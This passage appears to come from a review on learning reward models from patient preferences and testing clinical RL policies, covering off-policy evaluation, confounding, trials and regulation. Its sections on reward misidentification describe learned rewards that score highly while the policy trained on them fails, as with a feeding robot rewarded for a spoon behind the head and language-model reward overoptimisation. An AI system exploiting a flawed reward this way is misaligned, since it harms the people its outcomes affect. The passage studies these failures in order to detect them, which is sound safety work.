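Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them (kappa 0.910) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.917). This is good evidence that the model applied the scoring guide as clinicians would. The comparison doesn't show whether the guide itself is sound, because the clinicians had to use it too.

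The researchers then measured how far doctors' treatment had differed from the policy's advice. Each additional standard deviation of difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, a stronger link than for policies trained on other rewards. It was also associated with 62% higher odds of death, about the same as for a policy trained on survival alone (65%). The policies ranked in the same order among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the links were weaker.

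These associations do not show that following the policy would help. The policy recommended little treatment for milder cases and moderate treatment for severe ones, so patients who received much more than it advised were often those whose doctors were most worried. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for later deterioration. The same problem can affect the reward model, because each pair compares two different patients. If sicker patients received more drugs and did worse, the model may learn to penalise the drugs. Estimating from records how patients would have fared under the policy is a separate, difficult task.

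The notes are a reasonable source for some facts, such as whether shock resolved or a patient left hospital dependent on dialysis, but a poor one for value judgements. The researchers made those judgements when they wrote the scoring guide. It ranks every survival, even with permanent dependence on a ventilator, above every death. It ranks a slow death after prolonged organ failure above a sudden one, although some patients would prefer the reverse. It also tends to give patients who go to a hospice a score of 3, even if that was what they wanted. A doctor's summary rarely records what the patient thought of the result, and it ends at discharge, before the patient knows what life afterwards is like.

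A project could keep the facts that the language model extracted from the notes and ask other people to rank the outcomes. Former intensive-care patients and bereaved relatives could each compare short descriptions of the five outcome categories two at a time, which would take ten comparisons. If their ranking differed from the guide's, the researchers could rebuild the preference pairs and retrain the reward model without processing the notes again.

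## Testing the reward model and the policy before clinical use

A reward model may not match what respondents want, and a policy trained on an accurate reward model may still lead to poor treatment, so a team has to test both. The team tests the reward model first because those tests are cheap and put no patient at risk. It then tests the policy, starting with old patient records and ending with trials.

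### Accuracy on comparisons the model has not seen

The basic test is to hold back some comparisons during training and then count how often the reward model scores the chosen option higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the respondents' inconsistency keeps the highest achievable accuracy below 100%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows why this ceiling is easy to misjudge. Eighty-seven people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. Where they had first expressed a strong preference, they chose the same answer 74% of the time. The reward model predicted 73% of strong preferences among people whose comparisons it had not trained on.

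The 74% figure is how often two answers to the same question match, and a perfect model might match a single answer more often than that, so the model may be further from perfect than it seems. If people depart from their settled judgement 15% of the time on every question, two answers match about 74% of the time, and a perfect model would be right 85% of the time. If people are instead completely settled on just under half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, two answers still match 74% of the time, but a perfect model would also be right only 74% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy therefore lies between 74% and 85%, and asking some questions three or more times would help to narrow that range. The 74% figure is also a rough estimate, because it comes from 46 repeated comparisons and has a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

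A reward model's accuracy is suspect if it exceeds the ceiling set by agreement among human raters. In *TASTE* (2026), a collection of judgements about AI-generated graphic designs, a single rater agreed with a panel of five 74% of the time on average. The paper treats any accuracy above 78% as a probable sign that test answers have leaked into training. If a reward model will serve new patients, the team should keep all of each respondent's answers in either the training set or the test set.

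### Dangerous errors and neglected groups

Respondents may share a mistake on questions of fact, so the team should also measure accuracy on expert-checked labels. It should sort the errors by the harm they could do, because ten errors about a mild rash matter less than ten about chest pain.

A good average can also hide poor results for a small group. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 questions from six public tests of health chatbots. Only 4.6% explicitly concerned people over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. These tests were for language models, but a set of comparisons can have the same gaps. If 4.6% of the test pairs concern older people,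 a reward model that gets only half of those and 92% of the others right will still score 90% overall. A sample of 1,000 pairs would include 46 about older people, too few to measure accuracy precisely. The team should therefore set a minimum number of test pairs for each group.

Ordinary comparisons rarely include a dangerous option that looks attractive, so someone has to write such pairs deliberately:

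| What makes the dangerous option attractive | Safer option | Dangerous option |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | Plain advice to call an ambulance for chest pain | Well-written advice that leaves this out |
| A good average | 15 hours of glucose in range and no lows | 20 hours in range and one severe low at night |
| Apparent comfort | A lightly sedated patient who is sometimes restless | A peaceful patient who stays on a ventilator longer |
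| Agreement | A reply that corrects a patient's false belief | A reply that endorses it |

Someone who did not train the model should write the pairs, and the team should never train on them. The team should explain any failure before training a policy on the reward model.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on about 52,000 simulated preferences for each of three robot tasks. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward:

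| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding robot's recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two rules rank attempts the same way when the spoon is in front of the face. But the signed difference is zero at the mouth and negative behind the head, so the learned reward scores a spoon behind the head higher than one at the mouth. The test comparisons came from the same kind of attempts as the training data, so they could not reveal the mistake.

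The bad feeding policy scored an average of 277 under the learned reward, and the good one scored 124. Their true scores were −27 and 129. A high learned-reward score is not evidence of benefit. Training raises that score whether the reward is right or wrong, so the team needs to measure outcomes that training did not use, such as severe lows, hospital admissions or what patients report months later.

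Work on language models also finds that accuracy is a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a standard benchmark was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved the language model trained with it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy trained with a specially trained reward model reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. A policy trained for equally long with the off-the-shelf version had a rating of 542. A team should therefore test policies from several points in training, not only the last one.

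### Inspecting what the model rewards

A reviewer who can read the reward may notice a mistake that the test data miss. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, made this possible for simulated fast jets by learning a *reward tree*, a set of yes-or-no rules that sorts each moment of a flight into a group with its own reward. The method works as follows:

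1. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate an overall score for each flight from pairwise comparisons.
2. It adds rules, such as "Is the altitude below 50?", choosing at each step the one that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.
3. It gives each group of moments the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time each flight spent there.
4. It removes rules that contribute little.

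In one task, the agent had to chase another jet, stay 20 units behind it and keep above an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 groups, few enough to read. It had learned the altitude limit exactly, and the trained agent broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20, because none of its rules used a distance below 43. One group also had a high reward based on a single moment in one flight, when the other jet was far away.

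Bewley and colleagues could trace a reward back to the answers behind it. They found 49 comparisons between flights that had dropped below the altitude limit and flights in the neighbouring group, all favouring the flight that had stayed higher. In a medical project, a clinician who thought a rule was wrong could find the patients' answers that produced it and ask those patients what they had meant.

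Agents trained with the readable trees performed modestly worse than those trained with neural networks. They typically lost 4% to 12% of the gap between random flying and flying with the true reward, compared with about 1% at most for the networks. On two of the three tasks, the trees trained slightly worse agents even though they predicted preferences better. Formulas generated all the preferences, so the researchers knew which rules to look for. Nobody yet knows how easily a reviewer would spot an error in a tree learned from the preferences of real pilots or patients.

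A neural network can also be designed to score named qualities first and then combine those scores. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) do this for chatbot answers in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, and their system chooses which qualities people should label next. Researchers can estimate which features influence an ordinary network's scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses such methods to trace unstable preferences to an over-reliance on unreliable features.

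A simpler check, which works with any reward model, is to change one input and see whether the score moves in the right direction. If a reviewer adds a severe low to a recorded day of glucose readings and changes nothing else, the score should fall. If the reviewer gradually raises a steady reading from 40 to 300 mg/dL, the score should rise, peak in the healthy range, and then fall. The same check would have exposed the flaw in the feeding robot's reward as soon as someone moved the spoon behind the head.

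### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a new policy, using records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. *Importance weighting* does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

(chance that the new policy gives the recorded treatment) / (chance that clinicians gave it).

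If clinicians gave a drug to 20% of similar patients and the new policy always gives it, a patient's weight for that decision is 5 if they received the drug and zero if they did not. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses the common weighted version, which multiplies each patient's total reward by their weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

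The problem is that patients' weights multiply with each decision. If the policy always recommends one treatment and clinicians choose it half the time, then after ten decisions about one patient in 1,000 has a record that matches the policy throughout, and that patient counts 1,024 times. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon" because the number of records required can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

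The sepsis policy learned from discharge summaries makes up to 18 decisions per patient. If each decision had a 50% chance of matching the clinician's, one full-length record in 262,144 would match the policy throughout, and the Boston data contained 25,370 stays. With an 80% chance, about 457 of 25,370 full-length records would match. Importance weighting is therefore most useful for policies that differ little from current care, but those policies also offer the least potential improvement.

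The *effective sample size* measures how many patients an estimate effectively depends on. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four patients with equal weights count as four. If one has a weight of 9 and the others have weights of 1, they count as 144/84, or about 1.7.

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids these extreme weights. It works backwards from the last decision, fitting a model that predicts the total reward a patient would receive under the new policy. But where the records contain few similar treatments, the prediction is unreliable. *Doubly robust* methods start from such a model and use the weights to correct its errors.

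A November 2026 study by Pei, Bo and colleagues, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used both kinds of estimate. In their system, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes doses, and a separate model picks the one with the highest predicted value. On patients kept out of training, the doubly robust estimate was 0.214 higher for the system than for clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and the system's fitted Q estimate was also higher. Limiting the choice to doses that clinicians might give produced fewer extreme weights than leaving it unrestricted.

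Two estimates from the same records can still share the same mistake, because both depend on the records containing everything that influenced treatment and outcome. Removing detail before sharing the data can also matter. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that merging patient histories that must be kept separate for the evaluation can make the answer impossible to determine, however many records there are.

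### When confounding looked like improvement

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a standard evaluation can go wrong. The study used a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients and focused on 44,894 admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. An offline algorithm learned to choose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward came mainly from each patient's disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and used no preference data.

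Fitted Q evaluation found that the policy did slightly better than the doctors. The improvement looked more convincing when Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours. Rhee then changed the reward to remove the part that a patient's condition on arrival could predict:

| Reward | Estimated improvement over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
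| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus its prediction | +0.0033 | 0.13 |
| Disability and early worsening, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.29 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus its prediction | −0.0004 | 0.84 |

A model used 743 facts known before treatment to predict disability at three months, and it explained 70% of the variation. Suppose it predicts a disability score of 1 for a mild case and 4 for a severe one, and the patients end at 1 and 3. The original reward is minus the disability score divided by 6, so the mild patient gets −0.17 and the severe patient −0.50, which makes the mild patient's treatment look better. Subtracting the predicted reward changes these to 0 and +0.17, because only the severe patient did better than predicted. Doctors treated sicker patients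 more intensively, so the original reward could make intensive treatment look worse than it was.

A patient's condition on arrival is the same whichever policy treats them, so subtracting a prediction based on it should not change the true difference between two policies. If the estimated difference nearly disappears after the subtraction, much of it probably came from the evaluation's failure to separate severity from treatment. The test did not fully isolate the effect of the subtraction, because Rhee also retrained the policy on each reward and dropped some smaller terms from the original reward. Rhee estimates that the subtraction could have hidden up to 27% of a real benefit, but allowing for this raises the improvement in the third row only to 0.0045.

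A widely used check, the *E-value*, had missed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to affect both treatment and outcome to fully explain a result. The E-value for the improvement of 0.0101 was about 18, which seems very reassuring, but it does not account for effects through the reward, which is how the patients' recorded severity had affected the result.

Other figures should also have raised doubts about the improvement. At 0.0101, it was only 6% of the smallest difference that matters clinically, which is one point on the disability scale, or 0.167. The p-values came from 15 runs that reused the same patients, so they overstate the certainty of the result. Importance weighting could not show whether the improvement was real either, because the effective sample size was 94 out of 44,894, even with only two decisions per patient. The values that the algorithms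 had learned during training were even less reliable, at 5 to 131 times those from fitted Q evaluation.

The study covers large hospitals that already follow guidelines closely, so it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could improve stroke care. Its warning also applies to rewards learned from comparisons between different patients, such as the one based on discharge summaries. A team can run the same check by predicting the reward model's total score from each patient's condition on arrival, subtracting that prediction from the actual score and repeating the evaluation.

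### From records to patients

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* sets out six stages of evidence. A team first justifies the problem and the reward, then asks whether the records can support the comparison, estimates the policy's value, and looks for plausible conditions under which it fails. Only then does the team test the policy prospectively, and it continues to monitor it after release. The paper recommends that testing should progress as far as the risk permits through these steps:

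| Step | What happens to patients | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | Nothing | What the policy would do for past or virtual patients | How real patients would respond |
| External validation | Nothing | Whether the estimates hold in another hospital's records | Whether both sets of records mislead in the same way |
| Silent running | Usual care, with the advice hidden from staff | Faults with live data, and how often the policy disagrees with clinicians | Whether following the advice helps |
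| Limited decision support | Clinicians see the advice and can reject it | How people use, misread and override it | How much it helps, unless there is a fair comparison group |
| Controlled trial | Some patients receive care with the system and others without it | Whether outcomes improve | Very rare harms, or results in very different hospitals |

Most treatment policies in this field are still at the first two steps of testing. Tests of the PAINT insulin controller used three virtual patients. The sepsis policy learned from discharge summaries has been externally validated on records from Amsterdam, but both it and the system of Pei and colleagues have had only retrospective tests. Methods that combine a patient's priorities with treatment records have been tested on simulated patients. Testing of devices is further ahead because people can try a setting for a few minutes and stop. Researchers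 have tested exoskeletons, spinal stimulation and hearing aids on people, but only in small studies.

A controlled trial measures the combined effect of the policy and the clinicians using it, because clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore its advice. Researchers should specify in the protocol who can override the system and how the analysis will treat overrides. If they excluded every patient whose doctor rejected the advice, they might remove exactly the cases in which it was dangerous. To measure the effect of learning the reward from patients' answers, researchers could give one group the same controller with a standard reward.

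Trials designed to detect a reduction in deaths have to be large. A trial needs about 6,000 patients per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. For low-risk actions such as reminders, a *micro-randomised trial* is more efficient because it randomises each decision instead of each person. One hundred people with five decisions a day for 30 days provide 15,000 randomised decisions. This design suits actions whose effects appear quickly and fade before the next decision, so it would not suit a drug that damages the kidneys over several years.

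### How many cases rule out a rare harm

A test with no serious errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%. A clean record in 3,000 cases therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a rate below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, the upper limit after n clean cases is about 3/n:

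| Independent cases with no serious error | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One serious error among 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

The cases have to be independent. An insulin controller that acts every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in about ten days, but ten good days for one patient are little evidence that it will work for anyone else. The reviewers also have to notice the errors. If they catch only 60%, 3,000 clean cases count as 1,800 and the limit rises to 1 in 600. The calculation applies only to patients and conditions like those in the test, and only if the team did not use the same cases to tune the system.

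Whether the limit is low enough depends on how many people will use the system. At one serious error per 1,000 patient-days, 10,000 people using an insulin controller for a year would experience about 3,650 serious errors. No trial of ordinary size can rule out harms much rarer than this, so the hard limits described earlier and monitoring after release are still necessary.

### Monitoring after release

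The *Evidence Ladder* paper recommends tracking the actions a policy takes, outcomes for each patient group, uncertainty, overrides and changes in data quality. Changes in actions often appear first, so if a controller's average dose rises by 10% in a month, staff can investigate before anyone is hurt. The team should decide in advance which changes will lead it to review the policy and which will lead it to return patients to the previous version.

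Patients' preferences can also change during treatment, so the team should repeat a few of the original comparisons every few months. For a patient with the 20% deviation rate from the earlier example, three changed answers out of ten would be normal, while seven or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Seven or more changed answers are therefore a reason to talk to the patient before updating the reward.

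Missing responses also need attention, because patients who stop answering may be content, too ill to respond, or have given up on the device. If the system learns only from patients who keep responding, it will gradually fit them.

### What regulators require of systems that keep learning

In the United States, a company normally needs FDA's agreement before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule would make a system that keeps learning almost impossible to sell, so Congress created an exception in December 2022. A company can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

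FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 recommends that the plan contain three parts: the specific changes the company intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the maker specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

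In a plan of this kind, a company could specify that new answers may change a patient's weights in the reward model within a range it has already tested, and that every update must pass tests on the same set of dangerous pairs. An update that adds a new outcome to the reward or raises the maximum dose would be much harder to describe in advance. Such an update should go back to the regulator because it changes the device's objective.

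### What a reviewer should ask to see

The *Evidence Ladder* paper proposes that each study publish an "evidence card" stating what it has established and under which assumptions. For a policy trained on people's preferences, a reviewer should ask for:

- who answered the comparisons, what they saw, and which questions were about values and which about facts
- accuracy on unseen comparisons beside the estimated ceiling, with separate results for each patient group
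- every failure on expert-checked cases and on pairs in which the dangerous option looks better
- a readable account of what the reward model rewards, including what happens to the score when one dangerous event is added
- at least two off-policy estimates, with the effective sample size and the result after subtracting what the patient's condition on arrival predicts
- results on outcomes that were not part of the learned reward
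- the most advanced step of testing completed, and the policies the team rejected along the way
- the number of independent cases behind any claim about rare harm
- the hard limits, the plan for monitoring and updates, and the name of the person who can switch the system off
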